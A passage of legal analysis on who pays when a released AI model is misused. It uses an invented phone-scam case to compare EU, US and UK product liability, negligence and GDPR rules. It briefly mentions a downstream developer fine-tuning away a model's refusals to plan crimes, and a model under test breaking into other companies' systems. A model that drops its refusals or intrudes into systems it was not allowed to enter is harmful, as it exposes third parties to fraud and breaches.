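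A failure-to-warn claim is even weaker. As the court in *Garcia* explained, a claimant must show that the missing warning caused the injury, and somebody who already knew of the danger can't show that. A gang that downloads a model to run scams already knows of the danger. The 40 victims never saw the model's page, so a warning there would not have reached them.

### Did the defect cause the loss?

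The victims must still prove causation. The directive can lower the standard of proof to showing that a causal link is likely, but that would not help if the gang could have cheated 30 of the 40 people without the model, since the chance that any one victim lost money because of the model would be only 25%. The directive's presumptions are mainly for technical and scientific complexity, so they do not obviously help victims whose difficulty is that the police never found the gang's computer.

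The directive is more favourable to claimants when a criminal's act contributes to the damage. If a defect and a third party's act both caused the harm, the third party's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. If a burglar used such a flaw in a home-security app to disable the alarm, the app's maker could not reduce the damages it owes by blaming the burglar.

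That rule would stop the company from blaming the gang, but only after the victims had proved a defect and a causal link. In the burglary, the flaw is the defect, but in the phone scam the company can argue that the criminal used a product that had no defect.

In the United States, the company would again rely on the stranger's fine-tuning. An older version of the Restatement, which Florida and many other states have adopted, applies strict liability only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change". The fine-tuning stopped the model from refusing to plan crimes, and that change matters most to the victims.

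The victims might then treat the company's model as a component of the altered one. *Garcia* included such a claim against Google. Character Technologies' founders had developed a chatbot at Google before leaving, and Garcia alleged that their new product grew out of that work. The court said Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. It let the claim continue because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and had taken a substantial part in integrating it.

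The remark about public technology applies poorly to the company, which published the weights themselves and not just an idea for others to imitate. Those weights are physically present in the altered model. The company's better defence is that a component maker is liable only if the component was itself defective or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it. The company never had any contact with the downstream developer.

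### Why most scam losses are not recoverable

Pure economic loss is lost money that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property. Under the directive, only three kinds of damage give a right to compensation:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
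- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

The recitals state that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. A victim in the invented case who sends the gang €8,000 has suffered no damage to property, because the money was transferred rather than destroyed. All 40 claims therefore fail, even if the victims have won every other argument, and the company owes nothing towards their combined loss of €320,000.

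A bank that has refunded its customers could not recover the money under the directive either. The directive lets someone who has taken over a victim's rights sue in the victim's place, but the bank would be suing for the same unrecoverable loss.

Fraud victims who develop diagnosed depression because of the scam could recover some of their losses. The depression can count as personal injury, and the directive covers the resulting financial losses, such as therapy costs and missed wages. It would still not cover the €8,000, because the depression didn't cause that loss.

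American law reaches nearly the same result through the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the companies operating four oil tankers sued over faulty turbines that had damaged nothing else. The Supreme Court rejected the product liability claims, reasoning that a buyer who gets a bad turbine should rely on the contract and its warranties. The decision concerned maritime law, but most states have a similar rule.

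That reasoning doesn't fit the scam victims very well, because they bought nothing from the company and had no chance to negotiate a warranty. But they would probably lose even if a court rejected it, since strict product liability in the United States compensates harm to people and property, and the Restatement allows economic losses only when they result from such harm. Some states apply the economic loss rule more narrowly outside product liability. Florida's Supreme Court, for instance, confined it to product liability cases in 2013, which may give victims there a reason to sue for negligence instead.

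Britain's 1987 Act is similar to the directive on this point. It covers death, personal injury, and damage of more than £275 to private property. The Law Commission has provisionally proposed adding damage to data and to property that people use for both private and work purposes, but its key proposals do not include covering money lost to fraud.

Legislators have a respectable reason for excluding purely financial losses. Physical damage usually affects a limited number of people, while one mistake can cause financial losses for thousands of strangers. A manufacturer liable for all those losses, even when it was not at fault, could find it hard to get insurance. In fraud cases, though, the exclusion covers the loss that the criminal set out to cause.

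### If the scam software also deletes a victim's files

In a variation on the invented case, the gang persuades one of the 40 victims to install a program that the altered model wrote. After the victim sends the €8,000, the program wipes the family photographs from the victim's laptop, and a specialist charges €600 to recover them.

The table shows which losses each system would compensate if the victim could prove everything else.

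| Loss | EU directive | United States | Britain's 1987 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000 sent to the gang | No | Generally no | No |
| €600 to recover the photographs | Yes | Unsettled, because courts disagree about whether data is property | Doubtful |
| The laptop, if the program ruined it | Yes, unless the victim used it only for work | Yes | Yes, if it was mainly for private use and the damage is over £275 |
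| Treatment for a diagnosed psychological illness | Yes | Varies by state | Possibly |
| Sadness at losing photographs that nobody can recover | Only if national law compensates it | Rarely | Doubtful |

In the EU, the victim could claim the €600 but still not the €8,000, because losing the files did not cause the transfer. Even the €600 claim could fail if the facts were slightly different. If the victim had a free backup, there would normally be no financial loss to compensate. If the victim also used the deleted files for work, the directive would exclude those files, although it would still cover a laptop used for both purposes. If the gang had copied the photographs without deleting them, the victim would have to rely on data protection law.

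The deleted files are a recoverable loss, but the program did what the gang wanted, so the victim would still have to show that the company supplied its model commercially, that the model was defective because it could be made to write such a program, and that the company is liable for a version someone else altered. Few people would pay for expert evidence on these points to recover €600. If the same program had wiped thousands of computers, a consumer organisation might bring the claims together, since the directive leaves the EU's system of representative actions in place.

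## Claims for negligence and for dangerous activities

Negligence covers more cases than product liability because it doesn't depend on whether the artifact is a product or whether the releaser is a business. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) includes free releases with no commercial motive among the cases that only negligence is likely to cover. (Tort law deals with civil wrongs other than breach of contract.) The 40 victims in the invented case could therefore sue the university lab and the downstream developer as well as the company. But they would have to prove carelessness and explain why a careless publisher should pay for a fraud someone else committed.

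### Duty, breach and causation

In the United States, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. The duty to protect others from purely financial loss is much narrower, so the victims could lose at this first step.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty where a model causes financial loss by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. His example is a company's AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. A wider duty would help the scam victims only if the altered model itself interacted with them. Even then, the company could argue that its model refused to do such things until a stranger altered it.

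Judges also use the duty requirement to keep ordinary business decisions away from juries. American courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid driving licences. The company would ask for a similar ruling on publishing models. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may often need to limit the duty or dismiss weak claims early, but he calls the idea that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

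The victims must then prove breach, but nobody has settled what reasonable care means for software. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says this is why lawyers have struggled to build negligence claims against developers, who also disclaim all liability in their contracts. A disclaimer in the company's licence would not bind the victims, because they never agreed to it. They would still need evidence of what careful AI companies do, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that those norms are still emerging.

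The victims must also show that the careless part of the company's conduct caused their loss. If the company's fault was skipping a safety test, they must show that running the test would have prevented the loss, perhaps because the company would have seen the results and decided not to release the weights.

American courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The appeals court reasoned that when an act is careless because it raises the risk of a particular harm, and that harm happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. The scam victims would cite this case, which would help them most if nobody knew what the gang could have done without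 the model. It would help much less if the evidence showed that most of the victims would have lost their money anyway.

### When somebody else's crime is no excuse

A deliberate crime by a third party often defeats a negligence claim, because the criminal made a free choice that the defendant did not control. The main exception applies when the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. Requiring people to take precautions against theft would achieve little if a theft excused those who hadn't taken them.

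In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper. He was away for about two hours, during which a thief took a diamond bracelet. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

A photo editor in Florida died in the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. His widow sued the government, alleging that the anthrax came from a government laboratory with poor security. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to guard against theft and criminal misuse. The government later settled for $2.5 million, so no court decided whether the laboratory had been careless.

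The scam victims could use the same reasoning. Releasing the model could only have been careless because criminals might use it, so the company can't treat the gang's crime as an unrelated event. The company also deliberately gave its file to everyone, whereas the decorator and the laboratory never meant to let a thief in.

But both comparisons have weaknesses. The decorator had a contract with the householder, while the company had never heard of the 40 victims. Most people who download a model have lawful plans for it, whereas a stranger would have no innocent use for anthrax at home. Ramakrishnan says courts often recognise a duty to guard dangerous things against theft when the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. A court may not consider the loss of €8,000, though serious, as severe as a death from anthrax.

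English courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's wrongdoing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a company left a cinema empty, and young people started a fire there that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords found the company not liable because it hadn't known that intruders were lighting fires in the building, and nothing about an empty cinema made a fire likely. A company that knows gangs used its previous model for phone scams would find it harder to win on that basis than one with only a general awareness of crime.

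Of the three publishers, the lab again has the best defence and the downstream developer the worst. A developer who removes a model's refusals, trains it on fraud cases and posts it for anyone to use has created exactly the risk that came about, even if they only wanted help with their law degree. If they meant to help fraudsters, the victims could sue them for taking part in the fraud and wouldn't need to prove negligence.

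### Does it matter that the release was free?

American charities once had a defence against negligence claims, known as charitable immunity. Massachusetts adopted it in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. Most of them abandoned it from the 1940s onwards, partly because judges saw no reason why a charity's good works should deny compensation to the people it harmed, and partly because liability insurance had become easier to get. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, uses this history to argue that people who give away software should owe the same duty of care as anyone else. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, extends the argument to AI models.

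He supports it with the law on donated food and blood. Between 1977 and 1987, all fifty states passed laws to protect food donors, and a federal law followed in 1996, but none of these laws gives complete immunity. The federal law protects people who donate in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or do harm intentionally. Almost every state bars strict liability claims over infected blood but allows negligence claims.

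Choi would make an exception for research. Academics could share code on separate sites marked as unsuitable for commercial use, and riskier code could go only to researchers with credentials. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards, but would also allow a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research.

The history is good evidence that charging nothing is not a defence, but it doesn't show that a release was careless. The company's model in the invented case is closer to a donated kitchen knife than to tainted soup. The soup poisons people who eat it as the donor intended, but the model did no harm until a stranger altered it and a gang used it to lie to people.

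Free releases also differ from sales in who bears the cost of liability. A company that sells access to a model can easily pass that cost on to its customers through higher fees, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out. A free releaser has no fee to raise, so it must absorb the cost, insure against it or not publish. This is a reasonable argument for giving free releasers the same lighter standard as food donors, who are liable for negligence only if it is gross. Choi prefers the blood-donation model but accepts that legislators could choose the food-donation one.

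### Reasonable care in numbers

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose the company in the invented case could have prevented all of the uplift by giving the model's weights only to applicants it had checked, at a cost of €50,000. Suppose also that the gang would have taken €280,000 of its €320,000 without the model. The uplift is then €40,000, the losses of five victims. Spending €50,000 to prevent a €40,000 loss would be wasteful, so on these figures the company was not careless.

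The answer reverses if the company should have foreseen two or more such gangs, since the break-even point is 1.25. With ten gangs, the uplift is €400,000, eight times the cost of controlling access.

The result also depends on how well the precaution works. An approved applicant might leak the weights, or a gang might switch to another model. The table compares a precaution that prevents all the uplift with one that prevents a quarter of it.

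| Foreseeable gangs | Loss prevented if access control works perfectly | Loss prevented if it stops a quarter of the uplift | Worth €50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40,000 | €10,000 | No |
| 2 | €80,000 | €20,000 | Only if it works perfectly |
| 10 | €400,000 | €100,000 | Yes, in both cases |

The calculation so far leaves out honest users. If controlled access kept students and small firms from using the model, their loss would also be part of the burden. With ten gangs and a perfect precaution, open release would become reasonable again if honest users stood to lose more than €350,000. Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence over strict liability is that negligence can take the benefits to these users into account. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes but receives only part of the benefit.

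Even if the company was careless, the victims might recover nothing, because each must prove causation. On these figures, only five of the 40 people lost money because of the model, so the chance that it caused any particular victim's loss is 12.5%. Many courts require more than 50%. The same would be true of the other nine gangs' victims, so the company would pay nothing for the €400,000 of losses its carelessness caused. If a court instead awarded damages in proportion to the chance, each victim would get €1,000, and the company would pay €40,000 for each gang, which equals the losses it caused.

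### What a court could know about these figures

The court could establish some of the figures fairly well. Bank records would show that the victims lost €320,000. The company's own quotes, or the costs of other organisations that check applicants, would support the €50,000 figure. Internal emails and test results would show what the company knew on the day of release.

The €280,000 is much harder to estimate, because nobody can rerun the same fraud without the model. An expert could look at what similar gangs stole before such models existed, but gangs differ in skill and luck, so the estimate might easily be wrong by more than the €40,000 that matters.

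The number of gangs is uncertain for a different reason. The court has to decide how many a careful company would have expected before the release, not how many appeared later. Police statistics rarely record which model a fraudster used. Once ten gangs have appeared, a judge may also find it hard to believe that nobody expected them.

American juries do not normally get a formula. Under the California instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. They might never hear the €280,000 figure, and might be more impressed by an engineer's email warning that the refusals were easy to remove.

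### Does liability discourage testing?

Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits may give a company interested only in its own finances a reason not to investigate its model's risks. Investigating creates evidence, like that email, that the company knew about the risks, and such evidence can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. He finds this especially troubling for AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

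*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues the opposite, that transparency reduces liability exposure for responsible developers, based on case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Both arguments can be right, because records help a company that found little danger or acted on what it found, but hurt one that found a danger and released the model anyway. A company has to decide whether to test before it knows which of these it will be. Ramakrishnan also points out that makers of other dangerous products face regulators who push them to test and disclose.

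A second side effect is that the need to prove causation gives companies a reason to choose open release, which is riskier but leaves them with no logs that victims could use as evidence. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company must weigh this advantage against the chance that a court will find the open release itself careless.

The law professor Gabriel Weil is more optimistic about tracing. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, he expects harms from AI to be concentrated and traceable enough, though not perfectly, for liability to give developers the right incentives. That is plausible for hosted models, but much less plausible when a gang runs a phone scam from its own computer.

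Ramakrishnan doesn't think courts can solve these problems alone. He suggests legislatures could impose extra damages on developers who fail to investigate harms, but he doubts that would be enough and mainly wants independent oversight before harm happens.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American courts apply strict liability to an activity, such as blasting, only if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The corresponding English rule covers dangerous things that escape from somebody's land, so it is a poor fit for a downloaded file.

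Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants to apply the American strict liability rule to advanced AI. He wrote in July 2026, after an OpenAI model under test had broken into other companies' systems. He argues that safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk remains however careful the company is. In his view, strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to interpret cutting-edge research and would stop AI companies from passing their costs on to everyone else.

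Porcaro expects somebody to try this argument in court, perhaps over a scam, but admits that the rule has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not financial loss. His proposal also fits open releases badly, because it would make the company running a model jointly liable with the model's user. In the invented case the gang runs the model itself, so the proposal as he describes it would add nobody else for the victims to sue.

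In work that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil says that negligence focuses on whether the developer should have taken extra precautions. If current science offers no precaution that would have prevented the harm, a court cannot fault the developer for failing to take one, and it does not examine the decision to release the model. Weil was still calling for changes to the law in October, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

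Ramakrishnan replies that courts have found it careless to do something at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there. Ramakrishnan has the better argument on open-weight models. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers is an obvious precaution that a court can identify without advanced science.

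In a blog post for LawAI, Weil accepts that a laboratory should not be liable for publishing information that helps its rivals catch up and so makes the whole industry less cautious, because the connection to any later harm is too remote. The university lab could make a similar argument about its judgments, but the company could not easily do so about its weights, which are part of the altered model.

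Courts would have several reasons to reject strict liability for a release. They have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell or distribute them. The rule also has an exception for activities in "common use", so it would weaken as more developers release powerful models and the danger spreads. Dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from ordinary ones. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but finding flaws in computer code is useful to both attackers and defenders. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner can use the lessons to steal cryptocurrency. Few people would hold the developer liable for that theft. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

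Another of Ramakrishnan's objections concerns harm too large for the company to pay for. In his example, a company worth $5 billion risks causing a $200 billion catastrophe. It can lose no more than $5 billion, so it uses that figure to compare safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected loss if always liable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
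| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the company. Under negligence, the advanced programme could be cheaper, at $50 million, if a court accepted it as reasonable care and excused the company from paying damages. Ramakrishnan says negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his figures don't support this. The company's expected loss with no programme is $100 million, so avoiding liability can't justify spending $200 million. Yet the comprehensive programme would cost only $150 million more than the advanced one and prevent a further $800 million of expected harm. Neither form of liability would make a purely self-interested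 company choose it.

### Could compensation make victims less careful?

The economist Joshua Gans raises a different concern, that liability may lead targets to defend themselves less well. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) reproduces the summary of his October paper. In his model, AI providers sell the same service to productive users, attackers and defenders. Targets that expect compensation put less effort into defence, which raises the attackers' profits. Liability can also drive out productive users. The best level of liability may therefore be partial, and under a monopoly it can be zero if there are enough productive users.

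In Gans's analysis, liability can help when providers can add safeguards without spoiling productive uses, because too little liability encourages individual competitors to remove them. A rule requiring every provider to keep its safeguards would make liability unnecessary. That rule would achieve less for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

A companion paper, *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. Giving the bank the AI model first lets it repair some flaws before the attacks begin, and liability determines how hard it works in that time. But an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, so the bank's extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents, in which case partial liability may be best. With a long enough head start,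 full liability becomes best in the paper's main case, although the delay hurts everyone else waiting for the model.

These results are theoretical and apply only partly to the phone scam. Few people would be less suspicious of a caller because they might win a lawsuit against an AI company years later. A bank is more likely to respond as Gans predicts, because it would have less reason to question a strange transfer if it could recover every refund from the company. The effect on prices doesn't apply directly to a free release, where the company would probably respond to liability by publishing less.

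### The case for holding only the criminal responsible

Many people think the releaser should not be liable, because the gang chose to defraud the 40 people. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* quotes a critic with a version of this view, who says that making manufacturers liable for misuse "ignores people's agency in using the products they purchase". The post rejects that view, though its author once found it natural.

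The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Ramakrishnan cites, argues more narrowly that liability should attach to specific applications built for particular customers and not to the general models underneath them. The builder of a debt-collection service knows what it is for and can guard against abuse, while the developer of a general model would have to anticipate nearly everything that people do with language. Ramakrishnan rejects Ng's conclusion but shares part of the concern, since such a wide range of misuse is also difficult to insure. A rule that held only the criminal liable would also be clear, so a small university lab could publish its data without paying a lawyer to predict what a jury might decide in five years.

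Holding one person responsible for a harm does not reduce another's responsibility, which weakens the argument about free choice. The decorator's liability for the stolen bracelet did not make the thief any less guilty. The rule would also leave most victims with nobody to sue. That is a reason not to excuse a releaser who ignored an easy precaution after learning that gangs were using its models, though it does not by itself justify holding liable a releaser who took reasonable care.

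In the invented case, the lab does not share responsibility with the criminal. The company probably doesn't either, if it released an ordinary model when many similar ones were available and had no particular warning of fraud. But a downstream developer does share responsibility if they removed the refusals, trained the model on fraud cases and posted it without thinking about who would download it.

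## When the released data is about real people

The university lab in the invented case has had the best defence of the three publishers so far, because it only published information that other people made harmful. If that information identifies anyone, the defence fails under data protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates publication itself, so the lab could break the law by uploading its judgments, even if no criminal ever downloads them.

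The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which includes disclosing it or making it available. Most duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. For a university dataset, that is normally the university. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should count as joint controllers because they choose how to collect and prepare the data. This is a proposal rather than settled law, but the Belgian regulator has fined a researcher personally for posting raw data.

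### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

Personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. In pseudonymised data, codes replace the names, but someone with separate information, such as a key, can still link the codes to people. Anonymous data doesn't relate to an identifiable person, and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

The same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to a consultancy. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that whether such data is personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. The agency could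 identify the shareholders, so it still had to tell them who would receive their comments.

That ruling helps a hospital that shares coded records with one research institute. It is much less help to someone who releases data for public download, because the recipients then include anyone who might try to identify the people in it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, recommends in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that such data be judged from the perspective of those who will have access to it.

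The Board cites *OC v Commission* (2024), which closely resembles the lab's situation. The EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release saying that a scientist in Greece had misused a research grant. The release left out her name but mentioned the size of the grant and that her father worked at the same university. Journalists worked out who she was. The CJEU held that the office should have considered what investigative journalists could discover, and that the press release contained personal data.

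The draft guidelines propose three tests: whether somebody can isolate one person's record, link it to other information, or infer something about that person. If none of these is possible, the data is safely anonymous. A collection of fraud judgments will probably fail the first test, since no two frauds are quite alike. The lab would then have to examine whether somebody could identify a particular person from a single judgment, perhaps by combining it with a newspaper report.

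### How redacted records identify people again

People can still be identified from a court judgment after their names are blacked out. The judgment may give the town, the date, the defendant's job and the exact sum stolen, and a local newspaper may have reported the same trial with names. In 2019, researchers at the University of Zurich matched anonymised Swiss rulings on medicine prices with public lists of medicines and identified the drug companies in most of the rulings. A later Swiss study found that language models were poor at naming people in redacted rulings, but it tested models from 2023. Current models can search the web for the missing details, so the study is weak evidence that redaction still protects people.

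A few ordinary facts can single somebody out. Oh and colleagues cite a 2013 study of 1.5 million people's movements, in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of them. Singling out a record doesn't reveal a name, but anyone who knows where a person was at those four times can find the rest of that person's record.

In voice recordings, the feature that identifies the speaker is usually what researchers want to study. Software can compare an unnamed voice with those in podcasts or online videos. Distorting the voice makes this harder but may spoil the recording for research on accents or speech disorders. Faces raise the same problem. In an experiment published in 2014, Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman photographed students on a campus and used face recognition to match about a third of them to Facebook profiles. Face-search websites now let anyone attempt such matches.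 A collection of faces is therefore personal data even without names, but the GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data apply only when somebody processes the images by technical means to identify people uniquely.

### When re-identification is a crime

Section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller who de-identified it. Knowingly or recklessly processing the re-identified data is also an offence. The only penalty is a fine.

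The defendant has a defence if they prove that the re-identification was justified in the public interest, or was necessary to prevent or detect crime. There are separate defences for journalism and academic work, and for researchers who test whether the de-identification works. These researchers must reasonably believe the test is in the public interest, not intend to cause damage or distress, and notify the regulator or the controller, within 72 hours where feasible.

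South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act lets organisations use pseudonymised data for scientific research without asking the people concerned. But it forbids anyone using data under these rules from processing it to identify someone, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Anyone who identifies a person by accident must stop processing the information and destroy it. The Act has no testing defence as detailed as the British one, so a Korean researcher who wants to prove that a pseudonymised dataset is unsafe by attacking it should get legal advice first.

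These offences are aimed at whoever identifies the people, not at the publisher. But section 171 could also cover the lab if a British court had redacted the judgments and the lab, as a precaution, tried to identify people in them before publication. The lab would then need the court's consent or one of the defences.

### What research law permits

A controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data. According to Oh and colleagues, universities with a statutory research task can rely on the public interest, while private organisations usually rely on their legitimate interests. Relying on legitimate interests requires a legitimate aim, processing that is necessary for that aim, and a fair balance with the interests of the people in the data. Consent is also possible but awkward for an open release, because people may withdraw it and the publisher can't retrieve copies that others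 have downloaded.

Court judgments face an extra restriction because Article 10 of the GDPR allows data about criminal convictions and offences to be processed only under the control of an official authority or where the law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. A court's decision to publish its judgments doesn't automatically authorise a university to republish thousands of them as a dataset.

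Article 89 gives researchers some freedom in exchange for safeguards. They may reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it for longer and, in some cases, avoid informing every person individually. But if they can do the research with data that doesn't identify anyone, they must. In an April 2026 notice about draft guidelines on scientific research, the EDPB lists further safeguards, including ethical oversight, secure processing environments and protective measures for publishing results. Article 89 does not itself provide a legal basis for processing personal data.

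### The Twitter files that EU DisinfoLab published

In the summer of 2018, EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian non-profit that studies disinformation, analysed tweets about a scandal involving an aide to the French president. It used data on 55,000 Twitter users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into political groups. Critics attacked the study before it was published and demanded its sources. Nicolas Vanderbiest, a university researcher who volunteered for the organisation, posted raw data files on 5 August. EU DisinfoLab posted others two days later, and anyone with the link could download them.

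The files included users' descriptions of themselves, some of which revealed their political views or sexual orientation. One file linked named accounts to Russian media. The Belgian and French regulators received more than 240 complaints.

In *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), the Autorité de protection des données accepted that letting others check a study is a legitimate aim, but found the publication unlawful because the defendants could have achieved that aim less intrusively, by pseudonymising the data, deleting the irrelevant descriptions and giving access only to vetted recipients. The regulator also doubted that critics needed the raw data, since a better explanation of the method might have answered them.

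The regulator rejected EU DisinfoLab's arguments that the users had made their tweets public, that Twitter's terms mentioned research, and that account names were already pseudonyms. Some account names were real names, and people who post publicly still don't expect a stranger to publish a file labelling them pro-Russian. The regulator applied an exception for journalism to the study but not to the raw files, because nobody could have weighed the interests of so many people individually before posting the files.

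The defendants destroyed the data under a bailiff's supervision in September 2018. In January 2022 the regulator reprimanded both and fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200. The fines were low because the defendants were a small non-profit and an individual who had acted quickly to limit the damage, and because Belgium had not yet written its detailed rules for research and journalism. The maximum for breaches of this kind is €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Some countries, including Germany, generally exempt public bodies from fines. This may protect a state university from a fine, but people can still sue it.

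### Compensation for lost money and for fear

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation for "material or non-material damage" resulting from an infringement of the regulation. Material damage includes lost money, and the GDPR's recitals list fraud and financial loss among the possible results of a data breach. The rule on pure economic loss that defeats most product liability claims therefore does not block claims under Article 82.

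Non-material damage is harder to define. The leading recent ruling is the CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), from March. An Austrian man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked 13 days later to see his data, and claimed at least €1,000 when the company refused. The company said he made a habit of this. The Court restated what a claimant must prove:

- The defendant infringed the GDPR, the claimant actually suffered damage, and the infringement caused it.
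- Loss of control over one's data can count as damage even if nobody misuses the data, and there is no minimum level of seriousness.
- Merely alleging fear of misuse is not enough. The national court must check that the fear is well founded in the circumstances.
- A claimant whose own conduct was the determining cause of the damage gets nothing.

National courts still disagree about how much a claimant must prove. In November 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a music-streaming customer whose name and email address had appeared for sale on the dark web. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, report that the court treated loss of control as damage in itself. It held that an earlier theft of the same data could affect only the amount of compensation, because each new leak increases the risk of misuse. A German appeal court was stricter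 in March 2026. According to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026), the appeal court held that a claimant has not lost control of data that was already public or that nobody was realistically going to misuse.

Compensation is usually small. In a 2024 case about phone numbers and profiles taken from Facebook, the Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for loss of control alone. Allnutt and Becker note that the CJEU has ruled out considering the degree of fault when setting compensation for non-material damage, so a publisher does not owe less for having been careful.

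### The lab's judgments, with and without phone numbers

Suppose first that the lab in the invented case redacted its judgments properly. It removed the names, replaced exact sums and dates with ranges, left out towns and unusual jobs, and checked a sample against news reports. If nobody can identify the people in the judgments by means they are reasonably likely to use, the published file is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it. If the lab did the redaction itself, it still needed a legal basis for handling the originals. The gang's 40 victims have no realistic data protection claim, because the file never contained anything about them and the gang's use of it doesn't turn anonymous data into personal data.

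Suppose the lab left in the phone numbers of past fraud victims. The lab has infringed the GDPR, because nobody needs those numbers to study judgments. If it left them in by mistake, it must normally report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The risk is probably high, because fraudsters often call past victims again and offer to recover the lost money.

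To put figures on this, assume that the file contains 5,000 numbers and that the gang found 10 of its 40 victims there.

| Group | People | Possible claim each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the file, and cheated by the gang | 10 | €8,000 | €80,000 |
| In the file, but not cheated | 4,990 | About €100 | About €499,000 |
| Cheated, but not in the file | 30 | Nothing | €0 |

The lab could be liable for about €579,000, well above the €320,000 the gang took, and most of it would go to people the gang never cheated. Few people sue over €100, but a consumer organisation could bring their claims together. Each person would still have to show actual damage. Someone whose number was already on a public website may fail to do so, although the lab, unlike the website, also revealed that this person had been a fraud victim.

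The ten would have to show that the gang got their numbers from the lab's file. If the police find a call list that matches the file, this is easier than proving which model wrote a script; otherwise, it is about as hard. The lab couldn't escape liability just by blaming the gang. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the CJEU held in 2023 that a third party's crime does not by itself excuse the controller, which must prove that it is in no way responsible for the damage. That would be especially hard for the lab, because it put the numbers online itself.

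### When a model is personal data

The downstream developer trained a model on the lab's file, and deleting the file would not delete what the model learned from it. The EDPB rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and someone may be able to extract it.

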